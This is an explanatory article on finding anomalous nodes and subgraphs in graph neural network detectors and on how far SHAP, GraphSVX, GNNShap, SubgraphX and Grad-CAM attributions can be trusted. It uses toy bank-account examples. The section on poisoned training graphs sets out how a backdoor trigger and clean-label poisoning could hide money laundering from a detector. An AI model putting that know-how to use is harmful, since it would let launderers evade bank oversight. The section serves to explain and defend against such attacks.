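# Locating anomalous nodes and subgraphs with SHAP and Grad-CAM, and how far the explanations can be trusted

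## Graph models, anomalies and attributions

Graph anomaly detection is the search for irregular items in data that form a network. A graph consists of nodes and the edges that join them, such as bank accounts and the transfers between them, computers and their connections, or atoms and their bonds. Many current detectors are graph neural networks (GNNs), models that compute a vector for each node by repeatedly combining it with the vectors of its neighbours. Their output is usually just a number or a label. Attribution methods add a score for how much each node, edge or feature contributed to that output, and an investigator typically sees the result as a highlighted group of nodes. Two well-known attribution methods, SHAP and Grad-CAM, came to graphs from other areas of machine learning. SHAP builds on Shapley values from game theory, while Grad-CAM uses gradients and was first used to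 explain image classifiers. The conclusions an investigator can draw from a highlight, especially about manipulated training data, depend on what the model computes and which question the highlight is meant to answer.

### Message passing among bank accounts

In this example, the nodes of a graph are five accounts, A to E. A and B have each sent money to C, C has sent money to D, and D to E. Each node has features, which are numbers that describe it. Real systems use many. *Amatriciana* (2025), a money-laundering detector, describes each account by the smallest and largest amounts it sent and received, the variance of those amounts, and measures of how closely it clusters with other accounts. This example uses only one feature, the share of incoming money that an account passes on within a day. It is high for C and D and low for the rest.

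A GNN updates such numbers in rounds of message passing. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) breaks a round into three steps. First, the model computes a message between each pair of neighbouring nodes from their current vectors. Each node then aggregates the messages it receives, for instance by averaging them. Finally, it combines this aggregate with its previous vector to get a new one. For the five accounts, suppose each message is the neighbour's number, whatever the direction of the transfer, and the new value is half the old value plus half the neighbours' average.

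| Account | Feature | Neighbours | Neighbours' average | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | C | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.2 | C | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.9 | A, B, D | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| D | 0.8 | C, E | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| E | 0.1 | D | 0.80 | 0.45 |

The first round raised E's value from 0.1 to 0.45, purely because of its link to D. A second round raises it to 0.55. C now affects E's value too, although the two have no direct link, because D's value of 0.65 was computed partly from C's.

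In each round, a trained GNN updates every node's vector from its neighbours' vectors, using learned weights and usually a nonlinear function. After two rounds, a node's vector depends only on nodes up to two steps away. Ying and colleagues call this region the node's computation graph. It contains everything the model uses to make the node's prediction, so an explanation of that prediction can be limited to this region.

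The table also shows that averaging has a side effect: the five values ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 at the start, but only from 0.45 to 0.65 after one round. The survey *Deep Graph Anomaly Detection* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2024) describes this as oversmoothing. Repeated averaging can make anomalous nodes look like their normal neighbours, and designers of detectors take steps to avoid it.

### What a detector scores

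The final node vectors can be used for several tasks. Node classification labels each node, and edge classification labels each edge. Money laundering detection can be set up as either task. *MEGA* (2024) classifies edges, labelling each transfer as licit or illicit in synthetic data that records its timestamp, amount, currency and payment format. *TRACK* (Lim, Tae and colleagues, 2026) classifies accounts instead, on the grounds that bank investigators first pick suspicious accounts and only then go through the transactions. Graph classification labels a whole graph, such as a molecule or one customer's network of transfers. It requires a further step, the read-out, which merges all node vectors into a single vector for the graph.

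What a label means depends on the item being labelled. Lim and colleagues label an account positive for a given period if at least one of its transactions in that period is flagged. One flagged transfer therefore makes both accounts positive, which, as Lim and colleagues point out, doesn't settle whether both holders are culpable. Even a perfect explanation of a model trained on these labels would only explain why the model predicts that an account took part in a flagged transfer.

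Anomaly detectors usually give a score rather than a yes or no. Qiao and colleagues define the aim as learning a function that scores every abnormal item higher than every normal one, whether the items are nodes, edges, subgraphs or graphs. Only the order of the scores matters under this definition. A ranking is useful because anomalies are scarce and reviewers need to check the most suspicious items first. One financial fraud graph in the *GAD in the Wild* benchmark (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has 3.7 million nodes, of which 1.27 per cent, or roughly 47,000, are anomalous.

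Detectors compute the score in two main ways. Supervised detectors learn from examples labelled normal or anomalous, and their score is in effect the probability of the anomalous class. Others learn a norm without anomaly labels and score each item by its distance from that norm. Many of these are autoencoders, which compress the graph into short vectors and try to rebuild it from them. *GCTAM* (2026) credits a system called DOMINANT with pioneering this approach on graphs, by rebuilding both the node attributes and the table of links. The score is the rebuilding error, on the assumption that normal nodes are easy to rebuild and anomalous ones hard. Contrastive detectors instead typically learn to tell whether a node and a neighbourhood belong together.

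Some systems fall in between. *RAD* (2026) keeps the reconstruction error as its score but also trains on pairs of one known anomaly and one presumably normal node, so that the anomaly scores higher. In *GRAM*, Yang, He and colleagues (2024) use no anomaly labels but require a training set of only normal graphs. A newer group of generalist detectors learns from a collection of graphs and then scores unseen graphs without retraining, so whoever deploys one may never have handled its training data. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) train such a detector entirely on synthetic graphs in *Is Real-World Training Data Necessary for Generalist Graph Anomaly Detection?*

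The two main kinds of detector need substantially different explanations. For a supervised detector, the explanation must show why the model scores one class higher than another, while for an autoencoder it must show why the model reconstructed something badly.

Qiao and colleagues distinguish three kinds of irregular items: those with exceptional attributes, those with exceptional connections (such as a node that links separate communities), and those whose attributes stand out in their own community but would be ordinary elsewhere. The same account can therefore be normal in one graph and anomalous in another.

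### Attributions and explainers

The five accounts are simple enough for an exact attribution. After two rounds, E's value is 0.375 times its own feature, plus 0.5 times D's, plus 0.125 times C's. D therefore contributes 0.40 of the total of 0.55, C about 0.11 and E itself about 0.04, and these three numbers are an attribution. An explainer is a procedure that produces attributions for a trained model. If it also selects a small part of the graph as the basis of the output, that part is the explanatory subgraph. Here it would perhaps be D, E and the link between them.

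The calculation was easy for two reasons. First, the toy model only adds and multiplies by constants. A trained GNN has nonlinear steps in which the effect of one node depends on the others, so the total no longer divides into obvious shares. Second, the calculation treated an absent account as one whose feature is zero. If C is instead deleted from the graph, D has E as its only neighbour, the averages change, and E's value falls to 0.45, which puts C's contribution at 0.10. The difference is tiny here, but every explainer depends on some choice about how to represent absence.

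Two explainers built for GNNs need an introduction, since many studies compare SHAP and Grad-CAM with them or use them instead. The first is GNNExplainer. Given a trained model and one prediction, Ying and colleagues attach an adjustable weight between 0 and 1 to every edge of the computation graph, and a similar mask to the features. They then tune the weights by gradient descent so that the masked graph still yields the same prediction, while penalties keep the mask small, and they discard the edges that end up with low weights. Formally, the aim is the subgraph $G_S$, with its features $X_S$, that shares the most information with the prediction $Y$:

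$$\max_{G_S}\; H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S,\, X = X_S)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is fixed once the model is trained, so the method amounts to finding the small subgraph that makes the model's prediction least uncertain. When applied to a GNN that classified molecules by whether they cause mutations, the method picked out carbon rings and the chemical groups NH₂ and NO₂, which are known to be mutagenic.

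GNNExplainer has to learn a new mask for each prediction. To avoid this, Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020) introduced PGExplainer in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, which trains one small network across many predictions. The network takes the vectors of an edge's two end nodes, plus the vector of the node being explained if there is one, and returns a value that determines how likely the edge is to belong to the explanatory subgraph. Once trained, it handles new cases without further optimisation. It scores only edges, not node features.

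### Poisoned training graphs

Poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data to change what a model learns. One possible result is a backdoor, where the model learns to link a planted pattern, the trigger, to an output the attacker chose, but behaves as usual on other inputs. Guan, Du and Liu (2023) argue in *XGBD* that ordinary practice leaves room for such attacks, because graph data are hard to collect and people often train on datasets published by a third party.

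A backdoor trigger in graph data is usually a small subgraph. In the basic attack, described in *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (2020), the attacker randomly picks as many nodes in a training graph as the trigger has, replaces the connections among them with the trigger's, and changes the graph's label to the target label. A model trained on enough of these graphs learns to associate the trigger with the target label, because the trigger is what the altered graphs have in common.

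Suppose a bank trains a classifier on 1,000 networks, each showing one customer's transfers over a month and labeled "laundering" or "legitimate". An attacker picks four of the twenty accounts in one laundering network, removes any transfers among them, links each to the other three (six links in all), and relabels the network "legitimate". The other sixteen accounts are unchanged. The attacker does the same to 99 more networks, so a tenth of the training set contains this four-account pattern, the trigger. If the attack works, the trained model still detects ordinary launderers but classifies a launderer's network as legitimate when it contains the trigger.

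The false labels can expose the attack, since anyone who rechecks those 100 cases by hand will find laundering networks marked as legitimate. Clean-label poisoning avoids false labels. The attacker adds the four-account pattern only to networks that really are legitimate and keeps their labels, hoping the model will learn to treat the pattern as evidence of legitimacy. Some attacks combine the two methods. *Graph Neural Networks for Hardware Vulnerability Analysis* (2023) describes one in which the attacker plants the trigger in graphs of one class and flips their labels, and also plants it in graphs of the target class without changing their labels. Triggers needn't look unusual. *DMGNN* (2024), which proposes a defence, describes attacks that keep the trigger's features consistent with those of normal samples.

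### Three questions about a highlighted subgraph

An investigator may take a highlighted subgraph to show what drove the model's output, what is unusual in the graph, or what someone tampered with in the training set. In the easiest case, one group of nodes fits all three descriptions, which is perhaps why the three are so easy to confuse, but in other cases the nodes differ.

The first question is about the model's computation on one input. Suppose that an NO₂ group led the model to its prediction for one of the mutagenic molecules. NO₂ is ordinary chemistry, and no attacker had to put it there, so the answer to the second and third questions is "nothing", but highlighting the group is still correct. Knowing the computation completely doesn't remove this limit. The laundering model of Lim and colleagues allows an exact split of an account's score among its transactions, with contributions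 that add up to the score apart from a constant. They say this split describes the computation and isn't a rationale that any investigator has validated.

The second question is how a graph, or a part of it, compares with what is normal. For example, after an earthquake, a charity's account may receive small payments from thousands of strangers within a week. This is very unusual compared with the account's own history and its neighbours, and an autoencoder may well reconstruct it badly; *Graph Evidential Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2025) notes that normal but noisy nodes can end up among the anomalies for this reason. A supervised classifier that learned to use how fast money leaves an account may not use the number of donors at all. The burst of payments would then answer the second question but be irrelevant to the first, even though nobody has tampered with anything. The reverse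 mismatch also occurs, because fraudsters imitate the normal accounts around them, which Qiao and colleagues call camouflage.

One of the clean-label training graphs illustrates the third question. It is a legitimate customer's network into which the attacker has inserted four mutually linked accounts whose features match their surroundings. Its label, legitimate, is correct. Regular salary payments may be enough for the model to classify this network as legitimate, whatever it has also learned about the pattern. In that case, the salary payments drove the output, nothing in the network is especially unusual, and the four accounts are what the attacker changed.

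The third question is also difficult because it concerns the history of the training data. Two banks could have identical training sets in which four mutually linked accounts occur mostly in legitimate networks. At the first bank this is because family businesses tend to move money that way, and at the second an attacker put the pattern there. If both banks train in exactly the same way, they get the same model, and an explainer that works from the model and the network will highlight the same accounts in any new network, even though only the second bank has been attacked.

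## How Shapley-value methods score nodes and subgraphs

Shapley values divide a GNN's output among nodes whose effects depend on one another. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 for cooperative games. Players join a group one at a time, and each gets credit for the resulting change in the group's payoff. A player's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible joining orders. In a GNN explainer, the players are nodes, edges or features, and a group's payoff is the model's output when only the members of that group count as present.

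### Dividing a score among three accounts

Any group of players is a coalition, and $v(S)$ is the payoff of coalition $S$. If $N$ is the full set of $n$ players, the Shapley value of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The sum runs over every coalition $S$ that lacks $i$. The bracketed term is the value $i$ adds to $S$, and the fraction is the proportion of orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

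Suppose a detector scores a small network of three accounts, a, b and c. The score is 0.9 if a and b are both present, 0.1 if exactly one is, and 0 otherwise. The three accounts can join in six orders. Whichever of a and b joins first adds 0.1, and the other adds 0.8. Account a joins before b in half of the orders, so its Shapley value is the average of 0.1 and 0.8, which is 0.45. Account b also gets 0.45, and c gets 0.

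Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks*, recall Shapley's proof that only this rule satisfies four axioms together:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the payoff of all players minus the payoff of none. Here 0.45 + 0.45 + 0 = 0.9.
- Symmetry: two players that are interchangeable in every coalition, like a and b, get the same value.
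- Dummy: a player that never changes the payoff, like c, gets zero.
- Additivity: if a payoff is the sum of two other payoffs, a player's value is the sum of its values for those two. For a detector that adds the scores of two models, it makes no difference whether one explains the total or explains each model and adds the results.

The axioms govern how to divide a payoff once someone has chosen the players and the payoff rule, and both choices affect the result. If the pair {a, b} counts as one player and c as the other, the pair adds 0.9 in either order, so it gets 0.9.

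These values still leave out something an investigator would want to know. Consider a second detector that simply adds 0.45 for a and 0.45 for b. Its Shapley values are again 0.45, 0.45 and 0, and the pair again gets 0.9. But taking a out of the network lowers the first detector's score from 0.9 to 0.1, and the second's only to 0.45. Muschalik and colleagues capture the difference with interactions, which measure what a group adds beyond the contributions of all the smaller groups inside it:

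$$m(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T)$$

The interaction between a and b is 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.7 in the first detector and 0 in the second. The Shapley value splits each interaction equally among the group's members, so a's 0.45 in the first detector is its own 0.1 plus half of 0.7.

### What "absent" means

The example specified the score for every coalition. With a real GNN, an explainer has to compute each score by running the model on an altered graph, because the model can't leave an input blank. The explainer can delete the absent accounts and their links, isolate the accounts by removing only their links, or keep every link and overwrite the absent accounts' features with zeros or averages. This choice is part of the value function, the rule that defines the model's output when only some players count as present.

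The five accounts from the previous section, where money went from C to D and from D to E, show how much the Shapley values depend on it. The accounts' average feature value is 0.42. The table gives the Shapley values of C and D for E's value after two rounds of message passing, with E itself always present. The last row assumes that an account without neighbours keeps its own value.

| Treatment of an absent account | C | D |
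|---|---|---|
| Features set to zero, links kept | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Features set to the average, links kept | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Deleted or isolated | 0.05 | 0.40 |

In the last row, C's value is low because C can reach E only through D. In half the orders, C joins before D and adds nothing, and in the other half it adds 0.10. If a node is made absent by zeroing its features, D still passes on C's message when D is absent.

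The choice can also reverse the sign of a contribution. If E's own feature is also a player, it contributes +0.04 when an absent feature is set to zero and −0.12 when it is set to the average. Using zero compares E with an account that passes on nothing within a day, while using the average compares E with a typical account, which passes on more than E does.

Deleting a neighbour and isolating it give the same result for a prediction about one node, because an isolated neighbour sends no messages. The results can differ for a score of the whole graph, because the read-out may still include the isolated node's vector.

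Designers of explainers have given reasons for each option. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, keep the links and set features to zero, because GNNs are very sensitive to changes in structure. Muschalik and colleagues also keep the links but replace each feature with its average over the graph, because a GNN fitted to particular structures, such as molecules, performs poorly on fragments of them. Duval and Malliaros (2021), in *GraphSVX*, prefer to isolate absent nodes, since this removes their effect completely. None of these reasons is enough for an investigator to choose an option. Zero, for example, is often a meaningful value. For the feature in the table, it means that the account holds on to its money.

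The value function also depends on which output counts as the payoff. Yuan and colleagues use the probability of the predicted class. Muschalik and colleagues use the logit, the class score before the model converts it into a probability, because contributions add more naturally on that scale. The formula accepts any number, so for an autoencoder the payoff could be the reconstruction error.

### From counting coalitions to SHAP

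With $n$ players there are $2^n$ coalitions, and the formula uses the payoff of each one. Twenty players form 1,048,576 coalitions and forty players about 1.1 trillion. At a thousand model runs per second, computing the payoffs would take about 17 minutes for twenty players and about 35 years for forty.

Far more than forty edges can affect a GNN's prediction. *GNNShap* (Akkas, 2024) counted the edges that could affect a two-layer GNN's prediction for a node in six citation, co-author and web-page networks. The averages for 100 test nodes ranged from 25 to 858 edges across the networks, and one node had 10,530. Better algorithms won't make exact computation practical in general. *QGShap* (Jena, Shivottam and Mishra, 2025) cites proofs that computing Shapley values exactly is #P-complete for standard cooperative games, which makes it at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem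 whose solutions are quick to check.

Explainers therefore work from a sample of coalitions. The best-known way to do this is kernel SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. It turns the calculation into a regression. Each sampled coalition becomes a row of ones and zeros, with $m_i = 1$ if player $i$ is present, and the explainer runs the model to get that row's payoff. It then fits the additive formula

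$$g(m) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i m_i$$

to the payoffs by minimising the weighted squared error

$$\sum_{S} \pi(S)\,\bigl[v(S) - g(S)\bigr]^2, \qquad \pi(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

The weight is infinite for the empty and the full coalition, so the fit must match both exactly, which enforces the efficiency axiom. With these weights and all coalitions in the data, the fitted coefficients $\phi_i$ are the Shapley values.

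The three-account example is small enough to check by hand. The six coalitions of one or two accounts all have the same weight, 1/3. Matching the empty and full coalitions requires $\phi_0 = 0$ and $\phi_a + \phi_b + \phi_c = 0.9$. Under that condition, the squared errors that involve $\phi_a$ are $(0.1 - \phi_a)^2$, from a alone, and $(0.8 - \phi_a)^2$, from the coalition {b, c}. Their sum is smallest at the midpoint, $\phi_a = 0.45$. The same value is best for b, and the best value for c is 0.

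The additive formula fits poorly, even though its coefficients are right. It predicts a score of 0.45 for a alone, while the detector gives 0.1, and it is off by the same 0.35 for three other coalitions. It has no term for an effect that occurs only when accounts are present together. SHAP values computed without sampling error can therefore mispredict what happens when an investigator removes one account.

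The weights also explain the disagreement about whether to sample middle-sized coalitions. With 20 players, a coalition of one has a weight of 0.05 and a coalition of ten only about 0.000001, but there are 184,756 coalitions of ten. An explainer that samples only very small and very large coalitions leaves out a large part of the calculation, because sizes 4 to 16 together carry 44 per cent of the total weight.

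### GraphSVX

GraphSVX, by Duval and Malliaros, applies this regression to a GNN's prediction for one node. The players are the other nodes and the explained node's own features. Before the regression, GraphSVX removes nodes outside the explained node's computation graph, which have a Shapley value of zero by the dummy axiom. It also removes any feature of the explained node whose value is close to the dataset average.

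It then samples node coalitions and feature coalitions separately, keeping all the features present while it varies the nodes and removing all the other nodes while it varies the features. With ten nodes and ten features, this reduces the number of possible coalitions from 2²⁰ to 2¹⁰ + 2¹⁰, or 2,048. Duval and Malliaros report that this gave identical explanations with fewer samples. However, the separation affects how to read the explanations, because the feature values add up to the difference between the prediction for the isolated node and the average prediction, and the node values add up to the further change in the prediction when the neighbours are included. If an account's rapid turnover matters only because of whom it pays, all the credit for that combination goes to the neighbours.

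GraphSVX selects about nine-tenths of its coalitions in order of weight, starting with those that include almost none or almost all of the nodes and features. It samples the rest at random. For each coalition, it isolates the absent nodes and sets absent features to their dataset average.

Isolation creates a difficulty for distant nodes, the same one that lowered C's value in the table: a node two steps away can't affect the prediction if the node in between is absent. GraphSVX repairs this by restoring one shortest path to the explained node. The nodes along the path carry messages again, but with substitute features. (The text of the paper fills them with average values, while its pseudocode copies the features of the explained node.)

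For the five accounts, the repair with average features raises C's value from 0.05 to 0.18 and lowers D's from 0.40 to 0.27. When C joins first, an average account takes D's place, and C gets the credit for both itself and that account. This corrects an underestimate of indirect influence, but it also credits C with some of the effect of having any intermediary at all.

In the last step, GraphSVX fits the weighted regression and returns the coefficients. Duval and Malliaros prove that these are Shapley values if the regression uses every coalition, the features are independent, and the model is linear. The last two assumptions are needed because their value function averages the prediction over the values a missing feature might have had, given the features that are present, while GraphSVX runs the model once with the missing feature set to its average value. A GNN with nonlinear steps does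 not meet the linearity assumption. For predictions about whole graphs, the method can score nodes or features, but not both at once.

### GNNShap

Akkas's GNNShap treats edges as the players, so each edge gets a score. It starts with the part of the graph near the explained node and removes edges whose messages can't reach that node within the model's layers. In a two-layer model, an edge between two accounts that are each two steps from the explained node has no effect on the prediction for that node. On Cora, a network of research papers linked by citations, this removes 78 edges per node on average.

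GNNShap then samples coalitions of every size, with the number from each size proportional to that size's total weight. Many coalitions disconnect the explained node from all others. The model's output is the same for all of these, so GNNShap skips them, which avoids about a fifth of the model runs. It processes the remaining altered graphs in large batches on a graphics processor, then solves the weighted regression.

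In Akkas's tests, GNNShap took 6.7 seconds to explain 100 nodes of Cora with 10,000 samples per node, while GraphSVX took 908 seconds with 1,000. Most of that gap comes from the software, since GraphSVX's sampling rule took 24 seconds for 10,000 samples when Akkas ran it inside GNNShap's framework.

That second comparison also isolates the effect of the middle-sized coalitions. Removing the ten highest-ranked edges changed the model's output by 0.206 on average under GNNShap's sampling and by 0.200 under GraphSVX's, so both rules found influential edges about equally well. Removing the lowest-ranked 30 per cent should change the output little, and it changed by 0.009 under GNNShap's sampling and 0.062 under GraphSVX's. Neglecting the middle sizes mostly made it harder to identify the edges that don't matter. This matters more to an investigator who wants to rule accounts out than to one who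 only looks at the top of the list.

Akkas also recommends ranking edges by the absolute size of their values, because an edge with a large negative value influences the prediction too. In a fraud case, this would put a link that made the account look more suspicious next to one that made it look less suspicious, so the investigator needs to see each value's sign. The sampled values are not guaranteed to be accurate.

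### SubgraphX

SubgraphX, the method of Yuan and colleagues, scores whole groups of nodes. It treats the candidate subgraph as a single player, like the pair {a, b} in the earlier calculation, and the nodes outside it as the other players. There are far too many candidates to score them all, so the method also needs a search.

The search organises candidates as a tree. At the root is the entire graph, and each branch removes one node along with its links. If that splits the graph, only the largest connected piece survives, so every candidate is connected. To limit the number of branches, SubgraphX considers only the 12 nodes with the fewest links, or in a faster variant the 12 with the most. In each iteration it goes down the tree, one removal at a time, until the subgraph is small enough. At every step it chooses the removal $a$ with the highest value of

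$$Q(a) + \lambda\, R(a)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_k C(k)}}{1 + C(a)}$$

$R(a)$ is the Shapley value of the subgraph that remains after the removal. $Q(a)$ is the average value of the final subgraphs that earlier iterations reached through this removal, and $C(a)$ is the number of those iterations. The second term favours removals the search has rarely tried, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how strongly. After 20 iterations, SubgraphX returns the best final subgraph it has found.

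Suppose the three accounts form a chain in which a links to b and b to c, and the limit is two accounts. Removing c leaves {a, b}, with a value of 0.9. Removing a leaves {b, c}, which adds 0.1 if it joins before a and 0.8 if it joins after, so its value is the average, 0.45. The search therefore returns {a, b}. Without the size limit, it could return the whole network, which also has a value of 0.9.

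On larger graphs SubgraphX has to estimate each Shapley value. Yuan and colleagues count as players only the nodes within $L$ steps of the candidate, where $L$ is the number of layers in the GNN. The estimate then takes four steps:

1. Draw a random coalition of these neighbouring nodes.
2. Run the model with the coalition and the candidate present, and the features of all other nodes set to zero.
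3. Run it again with the candidate's features set to zero as well.
4. Record the difference, repeat 100 times and take the average.

The plain average of a candidate's marginal contributions approaches its Shapley value only if coalitions are sampled in proportion to their weights in the Shapley formula. One way to ensure this is to put the players in random order and use those ahead of the candidate as the coalition.

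Yuan and colleagues timed the methods on 50 molecules with about 25 atoms each. Enumerating the coalitions took more than ten hours per molecule. Sampling from all the atoms took 865 seconds, while sampling only from the neighbourhood took 78 seconds and gave explanations of about the same quality. GNNExplainer took 16 seconds, and PGExplainer took 0.02 seconds after 362 seconds of training. SubgraphX remains slow for larger jobs. Akkas left it out of the comparison because it took over 6,000 seconds on 15 cases from Cora, each with fewer than 50 edges.

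### When the values are exact

*GraphSHAP-IQ*, the method of Muschalik and colleagues, avoids sampling altogether for certain models. It relies on the limited reach of message passing, one step per layer. If the read-out merely sums or averages the node vectors, and the output layer is linear too, the graph's score is a sum of local terms. In a GNN with $\ell$ layers, a group can then have a non-zero interaction only if all its members lie within $\ell$ steps of some common node. The method runs the GNN only on those groups, computes their interactions and derives the Shapley values from them. With $\mathcal{N}_i$ as the set of nodes within reach of node $i$, the number of runs is at most

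$$\sum_{i} 2^{|\mathcal{N}_i|}$$

For one molecule of 30 atoms, GraphSHAP-IQ needed 7,693 model runs instead of about a billion. The size of the reduction depends on the shape of the graph. The five accounts have 32 coalitions. With one round of message passing, the method needs 20 of them, and with two rounds it needs all 32, because every account is within two steps of C. A hub account with 40 counterparties requires more than two trillion runs even in a one-layer model. Muschalik and colleagues tested the method on molecules, proteins and a water network, where nodes have few neighbours. Many transaction networks have hubs, and on those GraphSHAP-IQ would have to ignore interactions above a chosen size, which makes the result an approximation again.

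Exactness also fails if the read-out is nonlinear. When Muschalik and colleagues gave a GNN a two-layer neural network as its read-out, interactions appeared between atoms that shared no neighbourhood. The simpler parts of the explanation stayed similar, and both versions of the model relied on NO₂ groups to recognise mutagenic molecules. The guarantee covers logits but not probabilities, because the conversion to probabilities is also nonlinear. Muschalik and colleagues warn that many Shapley methods, including SubgraphX, implicitly treat interactions beyond the receptive field as negligible. SubgraphX's restriction is an approximation even with a linear read-out, because two nodes $2L$ steps apart can still interact through a node that is $L$ steps from each.

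QGShap computes Shapley values with a quantum routine that needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ queries for an error of $\varepsilon$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ for random sampling. Jena and colleagues describe the result as exact for graphs of tractable size. However, their algorithm first runs the GNN on every non-empty subset of nodes, and a classical computer can calculate the exact Shapley values from those outputs by ordinary addition. One of their test sets has synthetic graphs of at most 15 nodes, which require up to 32,767 runs each. The quantum step wouldn't reduce the 1.1 trillion runs required for a 40-node graph.

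*A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also gives exact results for Aumann–Shapley attribution, a continuous relative of the Shapley value, but only for the logits of a purpose-built GNN made of polynomial operations. A bank that already has a detector would have to replace it to use this method.

In all these cases, a Shapley value is exact only with respect to a particular value function. C's two scores in the table, 0.11 and 0.06, are both exact Shapley values, and they differ only because their value functions define an absent account differently.

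### Ranked nodes and suspicious groups

GraphSVX and QGShap return one score per node, and GNNShap returns one per edge. An investigator can build a subgraph from the few highest-scoring nodes or edges, but these may not belong together. SubgraphX returns a subgraph directly. GraphSHAP-IQ returns values for single nodes and can also return interaction values for groups up to a chosen size. In one molecule that the model correctly classified as containing a benzene ring, the group of the ring's six carbon atoms had the largest positive interaction.

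Consider a network with two pairs of colluding accounts, p with q and r with s. The detector outputs 0.9 if at least one complete pair is present and 0 otherwise. By symmetry, each account has a Shapley value of 0.225, so ranking the nodes doesn't show which accounts work together. Scoring each group as a single player doesn't help either. The true pair {p, q} gets 0.6, but so does the mixed pair {p, r}, because it completes a pair as soon as either q or s is present. The interaction $m$ does distinguish the two groups, since it is 0.9 for {p, q} and 0 for {p, r}.

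SubgraphX could still find the right answer if p and q transact with each other but p and r don't, because it only considers connected subgraphs and {p, r} would not be one. The same rule can also exclude the right group. If a and b from the first example transact only through c, {a, b} is not a candidate. With a limit of two accounts, the best available subgraphs are {a, c} and {b, c}, at 0.45 each. With a limit of three, SubgraphX returns all three accounts, including c, whose Shapley value is zero. Anyone who reads that subgraph as a list of suspects would include c, even though the detector doesn't use it. GraphSHAP-IQ would report the interaction of 0.7 between a and b directly, provided the detector meets its conditions, since both are neighbours of c.

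## How Grad-CAM and related gradient methods score nodes

Gradient methods such as Grad-CAM use only the original graph, whereas Shapley-value methods run the model on many altered graphs. The gradient of an output with respect to a number inside the model is the rate at which the output changes when that number changes slightly. One backward pass through the network computes all these gradients, so an explanation takes little more computation than a prediction. However, the rate of change at one point does not always measure how much a number contributed to the output. Grad-CAM also averages the gradients over all nodes, which can credit nodes that had no effect.

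### From images to graphs

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed Grad-CAM for convolutional networks, which classify images by sliding small learned filters over them. Each filter produces a channel, a grid of numbers called activations that measure how strongly the filter responds at each place. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of a class score with respect to every activation in a late layer, and averages the gradients over each channel's grid to get that channel's weight. At each grid cell, it adds up the weighted activations of all channels and replaces any negative total with zero, a step known as rectification. The resulting heat-map is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells for two of the networks in the paper. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, it closely resembled the map obtained by covering patches of the picture one at a time, and required a tiny fraction of the computation.

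On a graph, nodes take the place of grid cells, and each entry of a node's vector is one channel. Pope, Kolouri and colleagues made this transfer in 2019 in *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*. According to the survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2022), Baldassarre and Azizpour had been the first to adapt gradient methods from images to GNNs, but with older techniques than Grad-CAM. If $F_{k,n}$ is the activation of channel $k$ at node $n$, and $y$ is the class score before its conversion to a probability, the channel weights and node scores are

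$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\partial y}{\partial F_{k,n}}, \qquad s_n = \max\Bigl(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k F_{k,n}\Bigr)$$

Suppose a network has three nodes with two channels each. The read-out averages the node vectors, multiplies the first channel by 0.6 and the second by −0.3, and adds the results. The averages are 1 and 1.33, so the class score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Raising one node's first activation by 1 raises that channel's average by 1/3 and the score by 0.2. The same change in the second channel lowers the score by 0.1. These gradients are the same at every node, so the channel weights are 0.2 and −0.1.

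| Node | Activations | Weighted sum | Grad-CAM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | (0, 3) | −0.3 | 0 |

The weighted sums add up to the class score of 0.2. If removing a node means setting its final vector to zero, they are also the three nodes' Shapley values, because the read-out only adds the nodes' effects.

Rectification breaks this agreement by replacing the third node's −0.3 with zero. Setting that node's vector to zero would raise the class score from 0.2 to 0.5, yet Grad-CAM gives it the same score as a node with no effect. If the class is "laundering", the third node might be an account whose ordinary-looking payments nearly concealed the other two, and an investigator would want to know that. Selvaraju and colleagues rectify because negative cells in an image probably belong to other objects, and because keeping them made the maps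 worse at locating the chosen object. Neither reason applies strongly to a transaction network. An easy remedy is to show the signed sums or compute a second heat-map for the opposite class.

Pope and colleagues computed maps for both classes on three sets of molecules and two sets of scene graphs, in which the nodes are objects in a photograph. On average, at least 99.99 per cent of the highlighted nodes appeared in only one of the two maps. They count this as a strength of Grad-CAM, but rectification probably explains much of it. Training a two-class model pushes the two sets of read-out weights in opposite directions, so a node that raises one class score tends to lower the other, and rectification then removes it from the other class's map. Together the two maps covered over 90 per cent of the nodes on average in every dataset, so they recommend the method for graphs of moderate size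 and warn that it may be problematic on large ones.

Their version scores only nodes. *Edge-Level Explanations for Graph Neural Networks by Extending Explainability Methods* (2021) extends it to edges.

### Scores that belong to a neighbourhood

Grad-CAM usually uses the node vectors from the last layer before the read-out, after message passing has mixed each node's vector with those of its neighbours. Pope and colleagues explained models with three layers, so each atom's final vector depended on atoms up to three bonds away. A node can therefore score high mainly because of the nodes around it.

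The five accounts from the first section show how large this effect can be. Suppose a detector scores the whole network by averaging the five values after two rounds, which gives 0.581. The table compares each account's Grad-CAM score with the exact amount its own feature contributes to the total.

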